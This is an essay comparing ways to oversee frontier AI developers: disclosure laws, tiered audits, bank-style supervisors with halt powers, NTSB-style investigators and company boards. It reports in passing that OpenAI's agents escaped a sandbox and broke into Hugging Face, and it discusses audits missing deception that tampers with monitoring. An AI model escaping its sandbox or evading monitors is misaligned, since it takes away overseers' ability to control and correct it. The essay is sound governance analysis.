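Customers are probably the weakest part of this mechanism against catastrophic risk. A firm that buys a model to write software would suffer only a tiny share of the harm if a stranger used the same model to make a pathogen, so it has little commercial reason to switch. Insurers and courts could do more, because they can make a developer pay for harm to other people. Bommasani and colleagues suggest encouraging insurance for this reason. However, Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work better for the ordinary risks of using AI than for the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

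### What auditors would verify

Users can only respond to information they can trust, and much of what they need to know is secret. A developer has good reasons not to publish its model weights or the details of how someone might misuse a model to build a weapon. Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors inspect this material under secure conditions and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. Several of the writers work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have some interest in the market they want to create.

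The auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would look at deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft or sabotage of the developer's technology, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI.

They would also examine the whole company. An auditor could correctly find that a public chatbot is well controlled and miss an internal version with fewer safeguards. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error", meaning a wrong conclusion about the company drawn from a correct finding about one part of it. They define four AI Assurance Levels to show how many such errors and how much dishonesty an audit can rule out.

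| Level | Typical access | What the audit can catch | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Testing through the company's interface and a few internal documents, over weeks | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Any deliberate concealment; differences between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Deeper access to models, internal records and staff interviews, over months | Carelessness; selective use of favourable test results | Undisclosed training of models; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
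| 3, high | All models and relevant records, over several years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous checks, including of hardware, and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

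Audits at different levels support different kinds of conclusions, with different degrees of confidence. After a level 1 audit, the auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. After a level 2 audit, the auditor might report having repeated the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. The level 1 result would not prove that the model is safe, because at that level the auditor accepts most of what the company says.

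Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first level 1 audits. In January 2026 they judged levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible but thought heavy investment might make them feasible during 2027. The cost estimates are very uncertain, but cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle at the lower levels. Even $600,000 would be 0.12% of annual revenue for a company at SB 53's $500 million threshold.

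An auditor under this scheme could recommend repairs but not order them. The developer could fix problems before publication. Its board and senior executives would then receive the full report, as would regulators in some cases, and the public would get a summary. An audit's conclusions would lapse when the developer made a material change to the system. If the developer refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst. The consequences would come from the board, customers, insurers and investors.

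Brundage and colleagues don't think that these groups will be enough alone. Customers can't put pressure on a developer such as Safe Superintelligence, which is not focused on selling products, and other companies may see a short-term advantage in cutting corners. They therefore propose that governments require audits before buying AI for uses such as health and defence, and that a public oversight body be able to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also leave open the possibility of a general legal duty to undergo audits. These measures would all put pressure on a developer without giving the auditor a veto over its models.

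### Why evaluators and officials should not have a veto

One argument against a veto is that private evaluators lack democratic legitimacy. No voter or legislature has chosen METR to decide which products people may use. If it could withdraw a model, it could disrupt millions of users who had no way to take that power away. Brundage and colleagues would have private auditors make assessments, while governments set minimum standards, enforce them and provide democratic accountability. The lack of legitimacy is a good reason for a private evaluator to publish its judgement and go no further, but the argument doesn't apply to a regulator that a legislature has authorised to act.

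The case against giving regulators the power to intervene depends more on expertise. Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments find it hard to hire and retain enough specialists and to keep up with new kinds of model. An official who cannot follow the technical evidence might halt a harmless model or approve a dangerous one. Spreading oversight across several institutions also limits the damage from a mistake by any one of them. But officials who lack the knowledge to order changes may also struggle to understand the reports they receive, which is one reason the paper proposes that auditors interpret the evidence for them.

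Fixed rules also go out of date quickly, because standards bodies often take years to revise a standard, while models can change greatly in months. For example, Singer and Phillips-Robins warn that more efficient methods could produce dangerous models below SB 53's computing threshold, which the state will reconsider every year from 2027. Companies also learn to satisfy the measure a rule uses without reducing the risk.

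This last argument is strong against detailed technical rules but weaker against a general power to intervene. A regulator with discretion could respond to a danger that no rule had anticipated, provided its staff understood the danger, so the disagreement is again about whether regulators have enough expertise.

### Whether disclosure without enforcement is mere publicity

Critics of SB 53, including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), object that the law does not require developers to reduce the catastrophic risks they disclose to the public.

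Supporters can reply that their approach depends on strict enforcement of the accuracy of the information, rather than the safety of the model. *Transparency Policies* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2007) calls substantial penalties for missing or false reports "an essential element of successful systems" and adds that someone has to check the reports. The American system for reporting toxic pollution shows the risk of weak enforcement. Congress required factories to disclose their releases from 1986, but the Environmental Protection Agency developed no strategy for making sure that they reported, or reported accurately. More than a third of the facilities covered did not report at all in the early years, according to an estimate from congressional investigators cited in *Toward Collaborative Transparency*.

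SB 53 is stronger than that in one respect, because its fines cover broken safety commitments as well as missing or false reports. The law also doesn't have to supply every consequence, since customers can cancel contracts and insurers can refuse cover without any new legal power.

This reply answers the charge that disclosure is only publicity, but it only partly answers ARI's complaint, because a developer with an undemanding framework can still comply. It also depends on somebody discovering a false statement, which is much more likely with an outside audit. The reply is therefore a better defence of disclosure combined with audits, as Illinois has chosen, than of SB 53 alone.

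### A permanent answer or a first stage

Bommasani and colleagues suggest that existing regulators might be able to deal with dangers that incident reports uncover, without any authority specific to AI. On this point, they come close to the view that information will always be enough because other institutions already have the power to act on it. But they would also use the reports to find gaps where new authority is necessary, so they support relying on existing powers only where those powers are sufficient.

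Research on disclosure also gives reason to doubt that it can be a permanent answer to catastrophic risk. Fung and colleagues think disclosure suits problems where it is acceptable for some people to be better protected than others. They use leaded petrol as a counterexample. Congress could have required labels and let drivers choose, but it imposed a national ban because lead can damage children's brains and legislators would not accept that some communities would be more exposed than others. An engineered pandemic would also reach people regardless of which AI model they had chosen. By this test, disclosure is useful for learning about catastrophic risks but is a poor substitute for limiting them.

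Most prominent supporters of SB 53 treat it as a first stage. *Trust but Verify* calls it "a critical first step" that should not be "the final chapter". The guide calls for California to build up its pool of evaluators, obtain better information about serious incidents and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. In the American Enterprise Institute report, John Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point", which also allows for further measures.

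In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills that add to California's law. One sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ AI evaluators, and the other creates a registry of evaluators (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). He also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether to require embedded evaluators and define an adequate audit. These steps would improve the evidence. Supporters of a staged approach still have to decide how much evidence would justify giving someone the power to intervene. Uncertainty about AI is unlikely to disappear, and without that decision it could justify another round of reporting every year.

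## The case for overseers that can order changes and halt models

Some researchers would give an overseer broad powers over frontier models now, rather than wait for more evidence, and let it decide how far to use those powers as it learns more. They call this overseer a supervisor, meaning one with continuing access to a company and discretion to demand changes. Their usual example is the official who oversees a bank.

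### Supervision on the banking model

Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, defines supervision as a combination of strong powers to gather information and discretion to act on it. Bank supervisors can read internal documents, interview staff at every level and examine a new product before it goes on sale. They can also require changes when they see a worrying pattern. Wills would apply the same method to AI in stages:

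1. A law forbids certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision.
2. The developer sends supervisors regular reports on its activities, safety measures and test results. Supervisors can ask for more, read internal records and sit in on meetings.
3. At first, supervisors mainly spread good safety practices from one developer to the others.
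4. If they find a serious risk, they can delay a release or require changes to the model. In extreme cases they can revoke the developer's licence.

Wills agrees with many supporters of SB 53 that AI changes too fast for detailed rules and that the worst risks are still speculative, but he sees these as reasons to give a supervisor discretion. Legislators have to rewrite a rulebook when the technology changes, whereas a supervisor can respond to a danger that nobody foresaw. Oversight can stay light for years and tighten quickly without a new law.

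Wills accepts that giving officials discretion is risky. His longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, recommends supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than those risks, and supervision could work. He thinks frontier AI meets this test. The first condition is the hardest to establish, because nobody has yet tried the main alternative, disclosure combined with compulsory audits, on frontier developers. Illinois will require audits starting in 2028.

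A supervisor watches a company rather than a single product. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Michael Bennett goes further in an essay on the forum LessWrong and proposes "dedicated continuous supervision". Continuous supervision means that the supervisor receives information all the time. Large American banks, for example, send their regulators daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and supervisors meet the banks' staff in between. Dedicated supervision means that one team gets to know one company very well. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies.

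Bennett's supervisors would begin by examining how a developer manages risk and investigate further when something seemed wrong, perhaps by trying to repeat a safety test that had a surprising result. They would probably want access to logs of model outputs, the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and versions of a model that don't refuse dangerous requests. They would not necessarily need offices at the company, since British bank supervisors mostly work off-site, although American nuclear inspectors do have offices at power plants.

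One reason for such close attention is that companies learn to meet predictable reporting requirements, but can't prepare as easily for questions they don't expect. Another is that an overseer who arrives just before a model's launch could miss the most serious future risks. Developers concentrate their safety tests around the release of a new model, but Bennett expects these risks to arise earlier, while a company is using its best models internally for AI research.

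Continuous supervision is expensive, but Bennett counts only three to six American companies at the frontier. Overseeing them at the Federal Reserve's staffing levels would take 45 to 120 supervisors. That is more than the 36 people in the EU AI Office's evaluation unit, but a large government could easily afford that many if it can recruit them.

Bennett acknowledges that the comparison with banks and nuclear plants has limits. AI lacks the widely agreed measures of risk that those industries have. Governments supervise those industries intensively, but that does not prove such supervision works, since they may have adopted it for political reasons.

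### A supervisor who can stop named actions

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a narrower power, starting from the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026. Anthropic cited bank supervision as its model, but Rosenbacke and colleagues think Anthropic's plan leaves out what makes that supervision effective. A bank supervisor's pay comes from the state or a levy, so a bank cannot stop paying an official it dislikes. The supervisor can move from a question to a warning to an order, and the bank knows the next step in advance. The supervisor can also take actions such as freezing a product or blocking a dividend.

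They would therefore place an independent team inside each frontier developer, with an employee's access and money from a pooled fund that all participating developers pay into. A concern would go to a named senior person at the company, then to the board, then to an outside body, with a time limit at each step. At the top of this path, one person could block a short, published list of actions:

- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power;
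- releasing a model above a stated level of capability;
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox, meaning an isolated test environment.

This person would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss them. The item on sandboxes is a response to the escape of OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026.

Rosenbacke and colleagues also want developers to publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. If checking kept falling behind, a developer might be training its next model before anyone had resolved the questions about the last one. A long check would still not prove that a model is safe. Each developer would also state in advance which checks must finish before it takes the next step.

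For now, the proposal is only that a developer publish the name of the person who can stop a model and disclose whether anyone has ever used or tested that power. A contract between developers and the outside body would come next, followed by legislation. The proposal cites the New York clearing house, an association of banks that examined its members before the United States had a central bank and could expel those that failed. Statute later replaced this arrangement.

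Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a company facing a halt to years of work could withdraw from the contract or move the work abroad. They also concede that the theories they draw on do not establish that their measures would work, and they disclose that three of them work on tools for this kind of decision review.

### Why warnings need stronger powers behind them

Supervisors seldom use their strongest powers. In banking, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, they use the milder ones a thousand times for every use of the strongest. The best-known explanation of how this can work is the enforcement pyramid, which the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed in the 1980s and developed with the legal scholar Ian Ayres in a 1992 book. Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, gives an example with these levels, from the base upwards:

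1. persuasion;
2. a warning letter;
3. a civil penalty, such as a fine;
4. criminal prosecution;
5. suspension of the firm's licence or closure of its plant;
6. permanent loss of the licence.

Officials begin with persuasion, move up a level when a firm fails to comply, and ease off when it cooperates. The political scientist John Scholz had reached a similar strategy by modelling regulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating once but both do better if they keep cooperating. In many versions of this game, a regulator does well by cooperating until the firm cheats, then punishing it, and forgiving it if it reforms.

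Braithwaite takes a less cynical view of companies. He thinks most obey the law most of the time simply because it is the law, and that a regulator who punishes them first will lose their goodwill. Punishment also takes up staff time. A highly punitive mining inspectorate, he writes, "will spend more time in court than in mines". He thinks regulators must rely heavily on persuasion where technology changes faster than the rules, as it does in AI.

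But persuasion depends on the penalties for ignoring it. If a firm that receives a warning letter expects a fine for doing nothing, and prosecution after that, it is better off complying right away. If no penalty follows, only firms that already wanted to comply have a reason to respond. Braithwaite therefore argues that removing the strongest sanctions makes persuasion less effective, even if regulators would almost never have used them.

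An overseer would also need powers short of recalling a model, such as ordering another round of tests, switching off one capability or restricting the model to vetted customers. An agency whose only real power is to take a television station off the air cannot credibly threaten to do so over an ordinary breach, because the punishment is too drastic. An overseer that could only recall an AI model used by millions of people would have the same problem.

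The EU AI Office has a nearly complete pyramid of powers, from requesting information up to ordering a model's withdrawal from the market. California's strongest sanction is a small fine. An embedded evaluator can only try to persuade the company and, if the contract allows it, go public. Even a complete pyramid is useless if companies do not believe that officials will use its strongest powers. The Swiss regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse but never used the strongest before the bank collapsed in 2023.

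The evidence for the pyramid is weaker than the reasoning. Braithwaite and colleagues sorted 96 Australian agencies by how they enforced the law and found a group, which he calls "Benign Big Guns", that had enormous powers and hardly ever used them. The Reserve Bank, for example, could take over a commercial bank. This fits the theory, but he acknowledges that he could not tell from the data how well the agencies achieved their goals. An agency may never punish anyone because firms obey it or because it ignores their offences.

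A page on Braithwaite's own website, *Responsive regulation*, lists later publications that he regards as evidence of the approach's success, including a 2016 systematic review of what deters corporate crime. But Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, notes that regulators have found it difficult to escalate gradually in practice. He suggests that officials like the theory partly because it supports the professional autonomy they want.

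### What a test is worth if nobody has to act on it

An accurate finding can fail to change a decision. Suppose, for example, that a new model has a 2% probability of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model would cause society a loss of 1,000 units, and delaying any model causes a loss of 30. A delay gives the developer time to make the model safe. Without a test, release has an expected loss of 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, which is less than 30, so the developer should release the model.

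Now suppose that an evaluator has a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Among 1,000 such models, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Safe models | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

An alarm raises the probability of danger from 2% to 16/114, or about 14%. The expected cost of release is then about 140, so holding the model for 30 is the better choice, even though six alarms in seven are false. If the test raises no alarm, the expected cost of release is only about 4.5. Holding models after an alarm and releasing the rest gives an average loss of

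0.114 × 30 + 0.004 × 1,000 ≈ 7.4.

The test has reduced the expected loss from 20 to 7.4, as long as somebody acts on the alarms.

A developer may decide differently. Suppose it bears the whole loss from delay but only 5% of the harm, because most victims would be strangers who never recover damages. After an alarm, the developer's expected loss is about 0.14 × 50 = 7 if it releases the model and 30 if it waits. It therefore releases the model, as it would have done without the test, and society still loses 20 on average.

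A penalty for releasing a model after an alarm could change the developer's choice if the expected penalty exceeded 30 − 7 = 23. If the overseer imposed it only half the time, the penalty itself would have to exceed 46, and if it imposed it one time in ten, 230. A penalty imposed only after a disaster would have to exceed about 164, because most models that set off the alarm would cause no harm. Legislators could instead increase the developer's liability. The developer would hold the model if it were liable for more than about 21% of the harm.

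A supervisor who can halt the release does not need to get the penalty right. What matters is how reliably the supervisor acts:

| Arrangement | Expected loss per model |
|---|---|
| No test, and the developer releases every model | 20 |
| Test, and the developer decides | 20 |
| Test, and a supervisor halts half the models that set off an alarm | 13.7 |
| Test, and a supervisor halts every model that sets off an alarm | 7.4 |
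| No test, and a supervisor halts every model | 30 |

In this example, information and power are worth little separately. A supervisor without a test cannot do better than let every model through.

The result depends heavily on the starting probability that a model is dangerous. If fewer than about 0.4% of models were dangerous, halting a model after an alarm from this test would be worse than releasing it. Someone who thinks catastrophic harm from AI is very unlikely could therefore accept this reasoning and still oppose a power to halt models. A more accurate test would justify halting a model at a lower starting probability.

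Actual penalties can be very small by comparison. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the three months to 30 September 2026, according to a company filing reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). At that rate, the company takes in $1 million, the maximum penalty under SB 53, in about eight minutes. Suppose that delaying a model cost Anthropic one day's revenue, about $185 million. With the same proportions as in the example, a fine imposed half the time would have to exceed $280 million. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover would be well above that, at about $2 billion for the same rate of sales.

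A developer that ignores an alarm risks more than a fine. Customers might leave when they find out, and courts might treat the alarm as evidence of carelessness. If these costs came to 15 units, the expected fine would have to exceed only 8. But they arise only if outsiders learn about the alarm. The example also assumes that a developer cares only about its own costs. Braithwaite would object that executives have "law-abiding selves" as well as profit-maximising ones, and some would hold back a dangerous model without any threat. Penalties matter most when commercial pressure would otherwise outweigh those scruples.

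### Whether officials would misuse their discretion

Wills concedes that supervisors with wide discretion may make arbitrary or biased decisions, leave companies unsure how to comply, or block useful products. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows why companies might worry. In February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and labelled it a supply chain risk, after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to give way over concerns that the military could use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. The government normally reserves this label for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic said the label could put billions of dollars in revenue at risk (Fortune, 2026).

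The courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful. In August a federal judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). A month later an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different rule (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The dispute was about military uses of AI and did not involve a safety supervisor, but it shows that officials can threaten a developer's business over a disagreement and that a court may take months to rule.

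Supporters of supervision would limit the supervisor's power in advance. Wills wants a clear mandate that covers only the most serious risks. Rosenbacke and colleagues would specify what evidence a halt requires and how long the halt lasts, and give the developer a fast way to appeal. An emergency halt would be short, and only the outside body could extend it. The supervisor would also have to record decisions not to act.

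Each of these limits removes some of the discretion that lets a supervisor respond to an unexpected danger. The short emergency halt seems the best compromise. It lets one person act quickly on a new kind of risk, but someone else has to agree before a mistake does much harm.

Governments already have powers they could misuse against a developer, so refusing to create a supervisor would not prevent misuse. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a July 2024 review by the Institute for Law & AI, identifies the Defense Production Act, export controls and consumer protection law as among the most promising US powers for oversight, but concludes that a robust system would almost certainly need new legislation. Developers could be safer under a statute that limits what officials may order, and on what evidence, than under a government that improvises with laws written for other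 purposes.

Supervisors may also be too lenient, especially if they hope to work for the companies they oversee. Bennett quotes Wills's suggestions for reducing this risk, including moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years and making them wait several years before taking a job with a developer. Wills also warns that a supervisor's files would attract hackers. Bennett would have supervisors do the most sensitive model inspections at the company's offices, so that they never take away a copy of the weights.

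### Whether halting one developer would help its rivals

A company that stops while others continue may lose its place at the frontier without making anyone safer. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat this as a central problem and note Amodei's view that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down.

In the worked example, holding a model is less useful if a rival might release one that causes the same harm. But after an alarm, holding is still the better choice unless the chance of that exceeds about 79%. This threshold is based only on the harm from delay and the harm from the model. Someone who thinks losing the technological lead would endanger national security would add that harm to the 30 units and might reach the opposite conclusion.

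Rosenbacke and colleagues would delay the power to halt training and releases until a set number of developers had signed the contract, just as many treaties take effect only after enough countries ratify them. A statute could go further and cover every developer that operates or sells in a country. Either approach would reduce the disadvantage of being the only company to stop, but a foreign developer could avoid both by not signing the contract and not operating or selling in the country.

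Supporters look to international agreements to cover those developers. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that even during the Cold War, in 1987, the American and Soviet governments opened their missile sites to each other's inspectors. National banking supervisors follow common standards from the Basel Committee, which brings together authorities from 28 jurisdictions, and Bennett thinks AI could use a similar arrangement. But Amodei considers the more ambitious forms of global agreement unlikely, and without one the objection about foreign competition still applies.

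This objection is stronger against long halts than against supervision in general. Reading records, questioning engineers and ordering a repair might slow a developer very little. In the worked example, the supervisor holds about 11% of models, at an average cost of 3.4 units per model tested, and the other 89% are released on time.

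## The case for separating investigators from decision-makers

On this third view of AI oversight, one body establishes the facts but imposes no penalties. It passes its findings to a decision-maker, such as a regulator or a company's board, which must explain what it will do about them. Because the decision-maker has to respond, a safety finding can lead to action even if the investigators cannot order any. Publishing a finding does not by itself guarantee a response. Bank supervision does not need this requirement, because the same officials find a problem and order the bank to fix it.

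The model for this arrangement is accident investigation, and especially the work of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

### How an accident finding gets an answer

The NTSB is an independent federal agency that investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, along with significant accidents in other kinds of transport. It cannot write a safety rule, fine an airline or ground an aircraft. In aviation those powers belong to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Department of Transportation. The NTSB can only make recommendations, but the U.S. Code sets out what has to happen next:

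1. The NTSB sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation.
2. Within 90 days, the Secretary must reply in writing that the department intends to adopt all of it, part of it or none of it.
3. If the department will adopt any of it, the reply must include a proposed timetable. If the department refuses any of it, the reply must give detailed reasons.
4. The NTSB publishes the recommendation and the reply in a free online database.
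5. The Secretary reports to Congress every year on the airline safety recommendations that the department has refused or not finished adopting, and explains any missed deadlines.

The Secretary can therefore refuse any recommendation, but has to do so in public. The 90-day deadline applies only to the reply, and a new rule can take years.

Most NTSB recommendations succeed, but recipients accept more of them than they carry out. The NTSB has issued more than 15,800 since 1967, including 131 in 2025, according to its *Safety Recommendations*. In 2019 it reported that recipients had acted favourably on more than 80%. *Testimony of Mark V. Rosenker, Chairman* gives an older, more detailed count for the FAA, which had accepted 81.6% of the 4,704 recommendations it had received by then. The NTSB had closed 2,802 of them, about 60%, after acceptable action. Another 376 were still open, and the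 NTSB considered the FAA's response to 97 of those unacceptable. GAO's *Aviation Safety*, a review by Congress's audit office, found a similar gap in the 1990s. The FAA generally agreed with the recommendations it received from the NTSB and two other watchdogs, but had implemented 64% of them by October 1995.

Rejecting a single safety recommendation can have fatal consequences. In 1988, after a fire in the cargo hold of an American Airlines jet, the NTSB asked the FAA to require smoke detectors and fire extinguishers in holds of that type. The FAA eventually declined, judging that the equipment wasn't worth its cost. In May 1996, a fire in such a hold brought down ValuJet Flight 592 in the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. The FAA then required the equipment. The Arnolt Center for Investigative Journalism's *Up in the Air* describes other safety improvements that stalled for years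 over cost and competing priorities while crashes continued.

### Why an investigator might do better without penalties

After the ValuJet crash, the NTSB named the FAA's failure to require fire equipment as one of the probable causes. The FAA would have found it harder to blame itself. An investigator that makes no rules has no past regulatory decisions to defend, so it can consider whether the regulator helped cause an accident.

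The NTSB can also criticise legislators. It recently compared its own recommendations with the ALERT Act, a bill in Congress. The NTSB had recommended that aircraft carry equipment to receive position signals from nearby aircraft, and it pointed out that the bill would not require this in any of the five types of airspace compared.

This independence could matter for AI because the EU AI Office both investigates developers and penalises them. If the Office fully investigated how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, it would have to examine its own performance by asking why the EU learned of the incident from a company blog post.

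Witnesses may also have less to fear from an investigator who cannot punish them. For example, an engineer can admit a mistake to the NTSB, which does not issue licences. But this protection is limited, because the NTSB publishes its findings and the FAA, which does issue licences, can read them. The two agencies also work closely together on investigations, partly because the NTSB's budget is small, according to the Arnolt Center for Investigative Journalism. Separation would therefore also require rules on how a regulator may use what witnesses say.

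### A government institute that reports to a regulator

The simplest version for AI would have a government institute test models and a regulator respond to its findings. The United States already has the institute. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the government's AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. But no federal regulator has a duty to respond when the institute finds something dangerous. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models, and no British regulator has a duty to respond to its findings.

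Congress could copy the NTSB's procedure, but 90 days would be too long. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has criticised OpenAI's restructuring, reports that on 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents in the Hugging Face incident to one of the company's tests. The company disclosed the break-in 24 days later, on 21 July. A regulator might need to answer an urgent finding within days, and a finding about an unreleased model before the model launches.

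The NTSB usually starts with a crash, so nobody can deny that something went wrong, whereas a testing institute would often report that a model might cause harm that has not happened yet. A regulator could more easily dispute that finding and would have less to fear from refusing to act on it.

### Private verifiers under government supervision

Governments could also leave the technical work to private firms. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call their version of this idea "regulatory markets". A government would decide what outcome it wanted, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve it. Developers would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete for their business. The government would check the results and could revoke a regulator's licence. The separation is looser than in aviation, because the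 private regulator would set detailed requirements for its clients as well as checking them.

California considered something similar in SB 813. Under an early version, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have given civil immunity for harm that a model caused, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Legislators then weakened the immunity to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show this change, and also that a private body would have had to decertify a model that no longer met its requirements.

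A developer that received an adverse finding would therefore have lost its legal protection. But the prospect of that protection would also have encouraged developers to look for a lenient certifier. If the certifier missed a danger, injured people would have found it harder to win compensation.

Legislators removed both the certification scheme and the legal protection before Governor Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028. These verifiers may accept payment from the developers they assess, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending a verifier, for example over a conflict of interest or a misleading audit report.

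However, no developer has to hire a verifier, and nobody has to respond to a verifier's findings. Verifiers must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods, governance and funding, but not on their findings about particular models, so the reports would give officials little help in telling a strict verifier from a lenient one. The law gives audits one modest effect in court. An audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant to a lawsuit over harm but does not settle it.

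A companion law, AB 1405, will bar unregistered auditors from 2029 onward from checking compliance with state AI law. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both bills because they would create separate Californian standards while national and international ones were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both bills. Illinois goes further by making audits compulsory, but its law does not require the attorney general to respond to bad findings.

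### Auditors who report to a company's board

Auditors can also report to the developer's own board, as the White House accord proposes. Directors can act on a finding the same day, without new legislation. How much this achieves depends on what the directors can order and whose interests they serve.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has unusually strong formal powers. The board announced it in May 2024, and it could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved, according to OpenAI (2025). In October 2025 the company restructured its commercial arm as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, which OpenAI's nonprofit controls. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object, in return for commitments recorded in Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and California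 Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Several of them concern the committee:

- It belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract must give it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. He can attend the company's board meetings and receives the safety information that its directors receive.
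- In safety decisions, committee members and company directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit must tell California's attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority.

The power to halt a model that is within the thresholds is valuable because OpenAI wrote the thresholds before it knew what its later models could do. The California agreement also allows disputes to go to court, so the company could not quietly abolish the committee. But neither attorney general has to approve a model, and neither document requires the committee to publish its decisions or explain why it allowed a release.

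Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain quotes this testimony but doubts that the committee can oversee a company of OpenAI's size. The committee's members are part-time, and the coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them. As of September 2026, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. It was not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee, before the Hugging Face break-in, about earlier escapes from test environments.

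The nonprofit also owns a stake in the company worth close to $200 billion, which pays for its philanthropy. Directors who halt a model may reduce the value of the nonprofit's main asset. The rule that directors consider only the mission addresses this conflict, but outsiders cannot easily check whether they follow it.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has less direct power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its public sale of shares, describes the trustees as financially disinterested. They can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors but have no vote on other matters that go to stockholders. If the trustees learned that Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they could advise against it or replace directors, but the filing gives them no power to stop the release themselves, and the model could easily be out before they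 had replaced anyone.

The Trust's majority was also less secure than it looked. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that shortly before the share sale the Trust controlled four of the seven board seats but had left one vacant. Its appointees therefore held three of the six filled seats, and the chief executive could break a tie.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that a large enough majority of stockholders can also amend the Trust without the trustees' consent, as a "failsafe" against the trustees. The S-1 filing gives a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust, and sees it as a body for good corporate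 governance more than for AI safety. The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot check exactly what an override would require.

### What Meta's Oversight Board can and cannot decide

Meta has given an outside body both binding and advisory powers. Its Oversight Board, launched in 2019, reviews decisions about what people may post on its platforms. If the Board rules that a post should stay up or come down, Meta has to comply. For example, Meta restored a video by Taiwanese authorities warning about scams after the Board overturned its removal, according to *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a Just Security article by a founding member of the Board. The Board can only recommend changes to Meta's policies, but it tracks and publishes the company's responses.

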